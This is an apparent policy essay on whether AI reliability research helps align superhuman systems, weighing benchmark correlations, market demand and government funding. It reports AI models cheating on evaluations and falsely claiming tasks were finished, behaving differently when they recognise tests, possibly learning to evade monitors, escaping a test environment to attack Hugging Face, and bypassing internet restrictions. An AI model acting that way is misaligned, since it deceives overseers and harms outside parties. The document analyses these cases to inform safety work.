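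Running many tests helps less than it seems to when the tests share an assumption. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each of which misses a misaligned model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, a misaligned model passes all five about 0.03% of the time. But if half of each test's misses come from an assumption that all five share, it passes all five about 10% of the time. If the model had a 50% chance of being misaligned before testing, five passes would then leave a 9% chance of misalignment instead of 0.03%, even if aligned models always passed.

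Training on human approval can also make the remaining errors harder to find. A model might make 50 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. The model then makes half as many errors, but reviewers would catch only 18% of them, compared with 50% before.

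### Safety scores that rise with capability

If a safety problem disappears as models become more capable, a superhuman system probably won't have it, so research on it will contribute little to superhuman alignment. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) looked for such problems by comparing models' scores on safety tests with their general capability.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best separated the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, and they used it as each model's capability score. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, for example, and the much smaller Llama-2 7B Chat scored −1.86.

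They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between each safety ranking and the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The general tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. In the table, a higher test score always means a safer model. *Jailbreaks* are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

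| Area | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight research | Answer questions on long passages (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| | Answer graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 77.7% |
| Ethics | Recognise everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| | Avoid harming others in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| | Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
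| Truthfulness | Avoid common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Human preference | Hold a good conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| | Win users' votes against another model (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Robustness | Answer questions chosen to fool older models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| | Cope with typos and altered wording (AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++) | 65.5%, 45.8% |
| | Resist three kinds of jailbreak | −28.4% to −42.8% |
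| Bias | Avoid stereotypes and unequal decisions (CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval) | 28.5%, 33.2% |
| | Avoid stereotyped guesses when facts are missing (BBQ) | −37.3% |
| Weapons | Lack knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks (WMDP) | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the tests mostly tracked capability, and the results for computing power used in training were similar. A company could therefore safety-wash simply by building a bigger model and advertising its higher scores.

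Whether a problem shrinks with capability can depend on how researchers measure it. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09. The more accurate model gets a better score even though both are perfectly calibrated. Across language models, accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with Brier scores and a 20.1% correlation with a measure of calibration alone.

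There are several objections to using these correlations to decide what to fund. They compare different models, so they don't show how a research method changes a single model. Ren and colleagues accept that even the Brier score can be informative when researchers try several calibration methods on the same model, but reply that researchers tend to abandon such careful comparisons once a test becomes popular. A model may also remain capable in unfamiliar conditions but stop behaving well, in which case a rising score on familiar questions would be falsely reassuring. And as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation doesn't make a test a good measure of safety.

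The argument that safety research is merely capability research is weakest for work on oversight. Researchers use hard science questions, such as those in GPQA, to imitate the problem of supervising someone who knows more than they do. More capable models answer more of the questions correctly, but these experiments test whether a less expert overseer can tell which answers are right. The high correlation between GPQA scores and general capability is a good reason not to treat the scores as evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that oversight research only advances capability.

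### What later studies found

A much larger comparison supports the main finding but makes "safety" look less like a single property. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and dropped eight tests that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. On average, tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

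One widely used bias test includes a question that says Maria and John both often go to the gym, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Accuracy on the test correlated more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. This is often the only bias result companies publish when they release a model.

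Desai and colleagues also found that how a test was scored could affect model rankings more than what the test was meant to measure. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, those that used an AI model as judge tended to rank models similarly, even if they were meant to measure different things. A ministry that bought a higher safety score might therefore be paying for outputs that the judge model rates highly, whether or not they are safer.

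Tests of *agents*, AI systems that take actions over many steps, also give conflicting results. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models on four of these tests. In one, the model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69 out of 1, and five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that. In another, the score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, had the best score on that test, although it labelled 96% of the harmless records in the first test unsafe. It may have seemed safe partly because it was not capable enough to complete the harmful tasks, and a superhuman system would not have that limitation.

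In the same study, models that scored higher on knowledge tests did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew from 21 models to 40. Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests among seven models (−0.64), but it disappeared among 18 (+0.02). Their analysis is exploratory and tested each model only once, but it gives good reason to distrust claims about carry-over that are based on only a few models.

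### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Unlike these studies, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. It applied measures from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent tried 165 general tasks, such as web research, and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each.

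For each task, they calculated consistency as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that succeeds five times out of five gets 1, four times gets 0.36, and three times gets 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an operator can plan around a task that the agent never manages. Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness by how much of its accuracy an agent kept when they reworded its instructions, changed data formats or made its tools fail. They also recorded how well its confidence predicted success, and how often and how badly it broke rules. They left rule-breaking out of the overall score, since an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

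Two years of new models brought only small gains in overall reliability. Agents improved moderately at customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. They became better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but they remained inconsistent, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The small gain may be partly due to accuracy, because Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's predictability with the Brier score. On their scale, where higher is better, the two perfectly calibrated models in the earlier example would get 0.76 and 0.91.

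Consistency therefore seems to need research of its own, which benefits anyone who wants to sell or buy such research. Its value for superhuman alignment is less clear. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave out hostile attacks and the question of whether an agent's goals are good, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't want. Making that agent more consistent would make it pursue those goals more steadily.

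*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two qualities for agents that act on outside systems or keep memories: how well the agents recover from mistakes, and how well people can govern them. These are closer to what overseers of a superhuman system would need, because the ability to stop a system and undo its actions is useful whatever its goals.

### Cheating and awareness of tests

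All these measures assume that a model which passes a test did what the test required. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, found that this assumption could greatly change its estimate of the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

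| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. A customer would care most about the lowest figure, since a model that cheats hasn't done the job. Even that figure is too high if METR missed some of the cheating. Someone judging how dangerous the model could be might care more about the other two, because finding faults in a test environment also takes skill.

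Reward hacking occurs in models from more than one company. According to developers' figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, on coding tasks with no honest solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues say that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder. Customers want less reward hacking, so it is a natural subject for reliability research.

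A drop in detected cheating could be a bad sign. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehavior, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. For example, monitors might catch 80 of 100 incidents before retraining and only 16 incidents afterward. That could mean that 20 incidents remain and the monitors still catch 80% of them, or that 80 remain and the monitors now catch 20%. An ordinary reliability report would look the same in both cases.

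METR also observed that the model was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model might misbehave 10% of the time when it thinks a task is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 40% of tests, researchers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 6%. If a more capable version recognised 95%, they would measure 0.5%, even though it behaved the same in real use.

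OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Evidence that some work carries over

The best evidence that reliability work carries over comes from Anthropic's experiment with AI agents that design safety training, since the best methods also worked on larger models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also describes a trial in which a weaker model helped to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit of ten kinds of failure. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet's data contained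 only about 2,400 examples.

The two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index, and the early version of Opus already had some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet also aimed to improve results on the same audit that produced the final score. The trial suggests that a weaker model can find ways to improve a stronger one when it can use an automatic score to see which attempts worked. It doesn't test whether the weaker model could have judged the stronger one's work without that score.

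Researchers study that harder problem through *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which they train a strong model on a weaker model's judgements, including its mistakes. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right. If the strong model gets 90% after training on correct answers and 80% after training on the weak model's judgements, it has recovered two thirds of the gap between 60% and 90%. Researchers can calculate this because they know the correct answers. Nobody would have those answers for superhuman work, so researchers would have to predict how well the method worked.

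Other details of Anthropic's experiment are more encouraging. The rules forbade the agents to train a model on answers from a stronger one, and about three quarters of their methods used the model's own answers instead. This matters because the developer of the most capable system would have no stronger model to copy. When the agents worked towards only one safety test instead of several, the gains did not extend to other tests. A funder interested in carry-over should therefore pay for varied tests as well as better scores.

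The agents were also cheap and fast. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and gave each up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours, at about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods. But if it is even roughly right, safety research that a test can score may soon be cheap, and government funding would be more useful for research that no test can score.

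Bowkis and colleagues argued three months earlier that automation is most likely to mislead people in this second kind of research. Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise. Agents can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has discovered yet, and failures that appear only after days of work would be slow to study. The agents also cheated in at least 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none produced a method that the paper reports. But Chen and colleagues say their agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and more determined ones might.

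Interpretability has also proved useful in practice. The agents defended against jailbreaks by combining safety training with changes to a pattern inside the network that controls refusal. Earlier interpretability research had identified that pattern. Auditors of deployed models can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's own monitoring of the model's use inside the company revealed several incidents. METR praised OpenAI for not penalising the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, because such penalties could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

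Evidence from interpretability and monitoring could be useful even when nobody can judge a model's final answer, which gives these methods an advantage over most reliability work. But researchers would still have to interpret the evidence, and a more capable model might write reasoning that hid its real plans.

### The size of the carry-over by research area

No experiment has measured the carry-over directly, so the rankings below are judgements from indirect evidence.

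| Research area | Likely carry-over | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy and knowledge of ethics | Very low | More capable models improve anyway |
| Consistency | Low | It makes behaviour steadier whether or not the goal is right |
| Resistance to jailbreaks and other attacks | Moderate | Capability alone doesn't provide it, and AI overseers will need it too |
| Training against known failures | Moderate at first, then falling | It works on somewhat larger models but needs a score people can trust |
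| Interpretability and monitoring | Possibly high | They provide evidence beyond the final answer, if that evidence stays honest |
| Automated safety research | High for measurable problems, low for judging overall safety | Agents need a clear target |

Resistance to attack ranks above consistency because of an argument that Ren and colleagues list without endorsing. The argument is that an AI system that scores another's actions must withstand reward hacking by a capable system, much as a chatbot must withstand a determined user.

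Researchers could measure carry-over in some of these areas by developing a method on one generation of models and testing how much of its benefit survives in each later one. They would need tasks whose answers they knew but the overseers did not. Even a method that kept 90% of its benefit from one generation to the next would have only 35% left after ten generations. At that level of carry-over, reliability spending breaks even for superhuman alignment if 35% of the money comes out of superhuman alignment research. A method that kept 95% each time would still have 60% of its benefit after ten generations. The decline might not be steady, because a method that depends on human judgement could lose most of its value as soon as people can no longer tell good work from bad.

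## Market evidence on whether customers pay for safety

Safety research that carries over only partly to superhuman systems would still get done if customers paid enough for the improvements it makes to today's products. A bank may want an AI system that makes fewer mistakes but refuse to pay extra for one. It may pay extra to protect its own data but nothing to stop the model from helping a stranger plan a cyberattack. There is plenty of evidence that customers want reliability, less that they pay more for it, and very little that they pay to protect other people.

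### What businesses say holds them back

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly two thirds named security and risk as the top barrier to expanding their use of AI agents, well ahead of regulation or technical limits. Asked about particular risks, 74% considered inaccuracy highly relevant and 72% said the same of cybersecurity.

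McKinsey surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, who probably think about risk more than a sales manager would. Other surveys rank the barriers differently. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Data quality & availability top list of AI adoption barriers* reports that poor or missing data came first, at 52%, in a poll of more than 200 professionals. According to CIO Dive, the barriers in an EY survey of 500 American decision-makers included cybersecurity and privacy, but more than 60% also expected workers' fear of being replaced to hold back the use of agents.

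Companies that worry about AI's risks often buy it anyway. Three quarters of senior leaders at large corporations told KPMG they were concerned about AI's cybersecurity and privacy risks, which Cybersecurity Dive notes is at odds with how fast businesses are adopting it. Developers may therefore lose fewer sales to unreliability than the surveys suggest. The lost sales could also be hard to see if companies buy AI for drafting emails but don't let it handle payments.

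McKinsey also found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely to report that AI had affected their operating profit by more than 5%. It concluded that such spending does not hold back innovation. But an organisation that can spend $25 million is probably large and already committed to AI, so it might have earned more anyway. Much of the money also goes to things other than model research. Almost 60% of respondents said the main obstacle to responsible AI was a lack of knowledge and training, which a company can fix by teaching its staff.

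### What people will pay for

Experiments come closer to measuring what customers would pay. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked each participant to choose six times between two imaginary AI assistants, with the option of choosing neither. It varied the monthly price and three privacy features independently, then estimated how much each feature and each extra dollar reduced an assistant's appeal. Dividing a feature's effect by the effect of one dollar gives the amount people would pay each month to avoid that feature. If a feature lowered an assistant's appeal by 0.56 points and each extra dollar lowered it by 0.05, avoiding the feature would be worth 0.56/0.05, or $11.20 a month.

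That amount was what participants would pay each month to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations. They would pay $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training data. Price was the main reason for 38% of the choices.

Participants in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the financially optimal amount, and people who used personalised AI bid above that amount. This is encouraging for developers who invest in data security, but the label offered complete certainty, which few real certificates can offer.

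A safer product might also attract more customers without letting the developer charge each of them more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that a one-unit rise in trust in AI was associated with 1.52 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee for an AI agent, equivalent to an increase from 50% to about 60% of a group. Among people who would pay something, however, trust had no clear relationship with the amount. The amount also did not rise with the harm a bad answer could cause. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work and $2 for mental health support.

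Surveys find more willingness to pay, though respondents can say yes without spending any money. EMARKETER's *Consumers will pay up for more accurate AI responses* reports a Pearl survey in which 61% of millennials and 42% of Generation Z said they would pay for AI if its answers were better and more accurate. Bernama's *Usercentrics* reports that 52% of consumers would pay more, by an average of 7%, for brands that are open about how they use AI with customers' data. Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, commissioned that survey.

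### Harm to people outside the sale

All of these features and labels protect the person who pays. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats harm to everyone else as a market failure, because a product's price doesn't include it. One of its examples is a system that produces fake intimate images, which harm people who aren't its customers. It adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace.

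Suppose a safeguard costs $3 a year per customer and reduces expected losses by $1 for the customer and $10 for strangers. It is worth having, but the customer will pay only $1 for it. If courts made the developer pay half of the strangers' losses, the safeguard would save the developer $5, so the developer would install it. Legal liability can therefore turn a public benefit of safety research into a private one.

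CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease, argues that the strength of this incentive depends on the customer. A power company that used AI to run its network could face lawsuits and a damaged reputation if the system failed, so it has some reason to care about harm to others. Consumers have less reason to, since they may worry about criminals stealing their own details but care little whether the model they use makes cyberattacks easier in general. Governments are likely to be the most cautious buyers, but may also ask developers to relax safeguards.

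Gertz and Kilcrease also consider models that a developer keeps for its own use, such as writing code for its next model. These models have no outside customers to demand safety, and the developer may decide they need fewer safeguards because it will never release them. But such a model could still leak or misbehave, so Gertz and Kilcrease recommend that companies disclose serious risks from internal models to the government.

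Gertz and Kilcrease hope that businesses will become the largest market and that developers will compete to show these customers how reliable their models are. They expect this to bring "imperfect but nonetheless positive" benefits for national security. They draw on dozens of interviews and on reasoning about incentives, and they call a business-dominated market speculative.

### The market for assurance

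Customers willing to pay for safety still need to be able to recognise it. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) compares AI services to goods, such as car repairs, whose quality buyers cannot fully judge even after using them. A user can see a model's price and speed but may never learn how many of its answers were wrong.

Suppose customers would pay 100 for a reliable system and 60 for an unreliable one, and the reliable one costs 30 more to make. The reliable system is worth making because the premium of 40 exceeds the extra cost. But if customers can't tell the two apart, they will pay the same for either, and a developer that spends the extra 30 gets nothing back. A certificate would solve this if everyone believed it and it cost less than 10 per customer. If only half of the customers understood it, the average premium would fall to 20, which is less than the extra cost of making the system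 reliable.

Developers already publish model cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. CNAS finds that these cards differ between companies and seem written mainly for other AI developers, so a business has trouble using them to judge the risks of its own project. Groups such as METR also write their independent evaluations for researchers. A careful buyer may therefore end up with a riskier system than it wanted, or buy nothing.

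Insurance could put a price on reliability. If an insurer charged a hospital less for using a model that had passed certain tests, the discount would show how much the insurer thought those tests were worth. But CNAS reports that some major insurers are excluding AI from their general liability policies because they cannot estimate the risks, and that few companies offer separate AI insurance. Contracts could provide similar evidence if a buyer paid a higher fee in return for compensation when an agent exceeded its permissions.

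Brookings suggests a public source of comparisons, modeled on the testing of facial recognition software. Since 2017, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested algorithms that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by accuracy across sex, age and race. Buyers can use the rankings to choose a product. General-purpose models would be harder to rank, because a model's coding score may be a poor guide to the quality of its medical advice.

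*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) warns that developers have reason to write safety tests that their own models will pass. Paying outsiders to write the tests only partly solves this, since developers may prefer to hire those who write easier tests. The paper therefore calls for governments or philanthropists to support this work however much companies spend on it.

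### Anthropic and the open models

Anthropic is the usual example of a company that sells safety. According to CNAS, investor documents show that it gets most of its revenue from businesses and expects to become profitable in 2028, two years before OpenAI, which depends more on consumers. Citing one source, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. This pattern is consistent with cautious businesses paying for a trustworthy supplier.

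Anthropic's sales could also come from businesses paying for good code rather than for safety. CNAS says that companies have so far used AI mostly for software engineering and back-office work, and that the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, apparently surprised the company. Customers may also find Anthropic's models cheaper for a given task, or easier to buy through a cloud provider they already use.

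| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Safety | Banks and hospitals favour Anthropic more strongly than software firms do, and customers stay when a rival becomes better at coding |
| Coding | Customers leave soon after a rival does better on their own programming tasks, whatever its safety record |
| Price | Anthropic's share of sales moves with its relative prices while the models stay the same |
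| Distribution | Sales jump when another cloud provider starts offering the same models |

Customers' reasons for choosing a model are hard to separate. A programming agent that never deletes the wrong files is both safer and better at its job, and customers may stay with a supplier only because switching is inconvenient. The clearest test would offer buyers two models with the same price and coding ability, one with a better record of staying within its permissions.

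Safety could also help Anthropic even if no customer cared about it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a good safety reputation makes it easier to recruit talented staff, who could then build better models. In that case safety research would pay for itself through hiring, and a customer survey would not measure that benefit.

A safety policy can also cost a company money. In April 2026 Anthropic gave up sales by withholding its Mythos model, which had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws, from public release, although the announcement also advertised the model's capabilities. Anthropic also put government business at risk in its dispute with the Department of War over safeguards.

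Demand for open-weight models is a stronger reason to doubt that customers pay for protection against misuse. Anyone can download such a model, and a skilled user can remove its safeguards. A test by the security firm Enkrypt AI, cited by Brookings, found that R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and material related to chemical and biological weapons. The difference is one of degree, since U.S. government testers also got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, using publicly known jailbreaks.

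CNAS nevertheless sees considerable demand for open-weight models, and finds that a free one usually matches a leading closed model within a few months. This limits how much a developer can charge for safety. A business that chooses an open model may still care about its own safety, since running the model on its own computers keeps sensitive data away from outside suppliers. But it does not pay for a safeguard against what other people might do with the model.

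### What misbehaviour cost OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* describes the attack as lasting several days without any direction from OpenAI. The agents messaged one another about weaknesses in both companies' systems.

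OpenAI then lost time. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the company had paused some of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

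Delays like these could cost more than safety research does. If a new model would bring in $20 billion a year and a two-week delay meant losing two weeks of those sales, the developer would lose about $770 million, nearly twice Fox's upper guess at what the world spent on alignment in a year. The true cost may be much smaller, because customers can use the old model in the meantime and buy the new one later.

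Hugging Face was a victim of the attack, so OpenAI's losses show that a developer can suffer commercially for harming outsiders even when its customers are unaffected. This gives developers a commercial reason to fund research on containing and controlling their models, as long as someone discovers the harm and traces it to them, as happened here. GPT-6.1 Astra's flaw would probably have bothered customers too, since few businesses want an agent that takes unauthorised actions.

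The same losses could also make developers less careful. A developer that loses customers to a rival during a pause may investigate less thoroughly next time.

Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the break-in as evidence that Congress should fund assurance science, the research behind methods for finding and managing AI risks. It calls this science a collective good that companies underfund because they are competing to build more capable models and the returns are uncertain. These reasons add to the ones Trout and Tsoy give for too little private investment in safety.

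The group's other explanation is that the science is very hard. Interpretability methods still explain only part of a model's behaviour, and nobody has found a defence that reliably withstands attack. So slow progress alone doesn't show how much a lack of money is holding the field back. If difficulty is the main reason for slow progress, a larger budget will help less than the market-failure argument implies.

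### What companies study

Published papers give some idea of which safety topics companies research. Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by topic and considered whether research on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

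| Topic | Share of papers | Effect on the product's usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 39% | Makes models much more helpful |
| Interpretability of a model's inner workings | 24% | Indirect, by helping developers design better models |
| Robustness | 13% | Allows use where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | May teach developers how to improve capabilities |
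| Power-seeking | 4% | Could make agents less effective |
| Honesty | 4% | Reduces false answers |
| Safety by design, such as mathematical guarantees | 3% | Unlikely to help soon |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 3% | Little |
| Small models built to misbehave, for study | 1% | Little |

The search found no papers mainly about interactions between AI systems or about controlling models that might be misaligned. Companies may have done more work on these topics. The search missed related work by DeepMind on interacting agents, and developers have good reason to keep defences secret from attackers.

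Commercial value explains part of the pattern. Human feedback, which had already made chatbots more useful, received by far the most attention. But honesty had only three papers, although it would also help sales, while interpretability had 19 despite its uncertain returns. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may matter more here than ordinary business incentives.

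They expected three topics to remain neglected without outside money: safety by design, the study of deliberately misaligned models, and interactions between AI systems. They thought companies would have little incentive to study the last because it is hard to say whose system caused a joint failure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to one company, so the blame was clear. The incident may have given developers a reason to study co-operation among their own agents, but much less reason to study how those agents behave with a competitor's.

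*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a larger count, covering 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. In a separate keyword search of all the institutions' papers on generative AI, 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

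Papers on made-up facts and coding errors were about 1.6% of the companies' output and 0.8% of the universities', while papers on misinformation were 0.5% and 1.5%. Customers suffer directly when a model invents a fact, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. The numbers are small, with 24 company papers on errors and eight on misinformation, and a search of titles and abstracts will miss some work.

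Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to commercial pressure. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product may help someone sue it. They also blame a long-standing concern with existential risk, which draws attention to the model and away from how people use it. If they are right, companies have done some research on distant dangers because of their founders' beliefs, and might do less as investors gain influence.

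*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers the whole field, including universities. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to about 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. The change followed the spread of chatbots. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less research. If the total number of safety papers had tripled, the number on interpretability and related work would still have grown by about three quarters. But agent foundations, the most theoretical work on how goal-directed systems behave, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, so the field would have had to grow about 29-fold for the number of those papers to stay the same.

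Companies can also abandon expensive work before it leads to papers. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel writes that in 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on aligning superhuman AI, then disbanded the team less than a year later. Haykel proposes a 25% tax credit for developers that increase their spending on safety and security research. Developers claiming the credit would have to publish their findings, with sensitive details removed, so that others could benefit.

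The amount of new research the credit would fund depends on its details. In Haykel's example, a developer that spends $40 million gets a credit of $10 million. If the credit applies to all of its spending, a developer that spent $39 million the year before would receive $10 million for adding $1 million of research. Haykel also describes the $10 million as income exempt from tax. At the American corporate rate of 21%, that exemption would be worth only $2.1 million, or about 5% of the developer's spending.

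The credit would cover eight areas, including alignment and interpretability but also data privacy, fairness and how people work with AI. A developer could qualify by doing only research that its customers already reward. To support the topics that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect, the government would have to offer a higher credit rate for them or fund the research directly.

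## What the American and British governments have funded

The United States funded research on understandable and robust AI for years before the AI Action Plan called for more of it. Much of the money came through DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. DARPA's older programmes give some idea of what a defence ministry funds when it wants AI it can trust. DARPA has published the research problems for its newest programme, AI Forge, in enough detail to compare them with the problems of aligning superhuman AI.

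### Explanations for analysts and operators

DARPA ran its explainable AI programme for four years from May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the two kinds of user the programme was meant to help. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that searches huge collections of images and video, and has to discard many false alarms. An operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission needs to know beforehand where it is likely to fail. DARPA wanted systems that could explain to these users their decisions, their strengths and weaknesses, and how they would behave in future.

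Eleven teams built these systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA's planners saw a tradeoff between accuracy and ease of explanation, since neural networks were among the most accurate methods and the hardest to explain, while simple decision trees were easy to explain but less accurate. The teams therefore looked for methods that people could understand and that performed almost as well, in effect seeking a low alignment tax.

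The teams planned experiments to test whether explanations helped. People would do the same task with full explanations, partial explanations or none, or with an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. The teams would measure how satisfied people were, how well they could predict the system's behavior, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when it deserved trust.

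User satisfaction alone could be a misleading measure of whether a system's explanations help. Suppose a system makes 20 mistakes in 100 recommendations, and an analyst working without explanations catches 8 of them. If convincing explanations lead her to catch only 2, her error rate rises from 12% to 18%, even though she may like the system more.

This kind of test works only when the experimenters know which recommendations were right. A defence ministry can use it to learn whether explanations help analysts find trucks in a video, but not whether they would help anyone supervise a system whose conclusions nobody could check.

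### Defences against deception

In 2019 DARPA launched the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. DARPA (2019) illustrated such deception with a self-driving car that read an altered stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. Existing defences protected against particular attacks chosen in advance, and DARPA wanted defences that would work more broadly. DARPA's *GARD* adds that attackers needed less and less knowledge of their target systems and were getting better at defeating countermeasures.

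The programme's lasting products include a set of testing tools. DARPA (2021) describes a testbed called Armory, in which researchers can try a defence against known attacks and then change the scenario to see whether it still works. Armory uses a software library that academics had built to share with one another, and that GARD's researchers were extending. Developers can test their own products with the library, so some of the benefit reaches people outside the armed forces.

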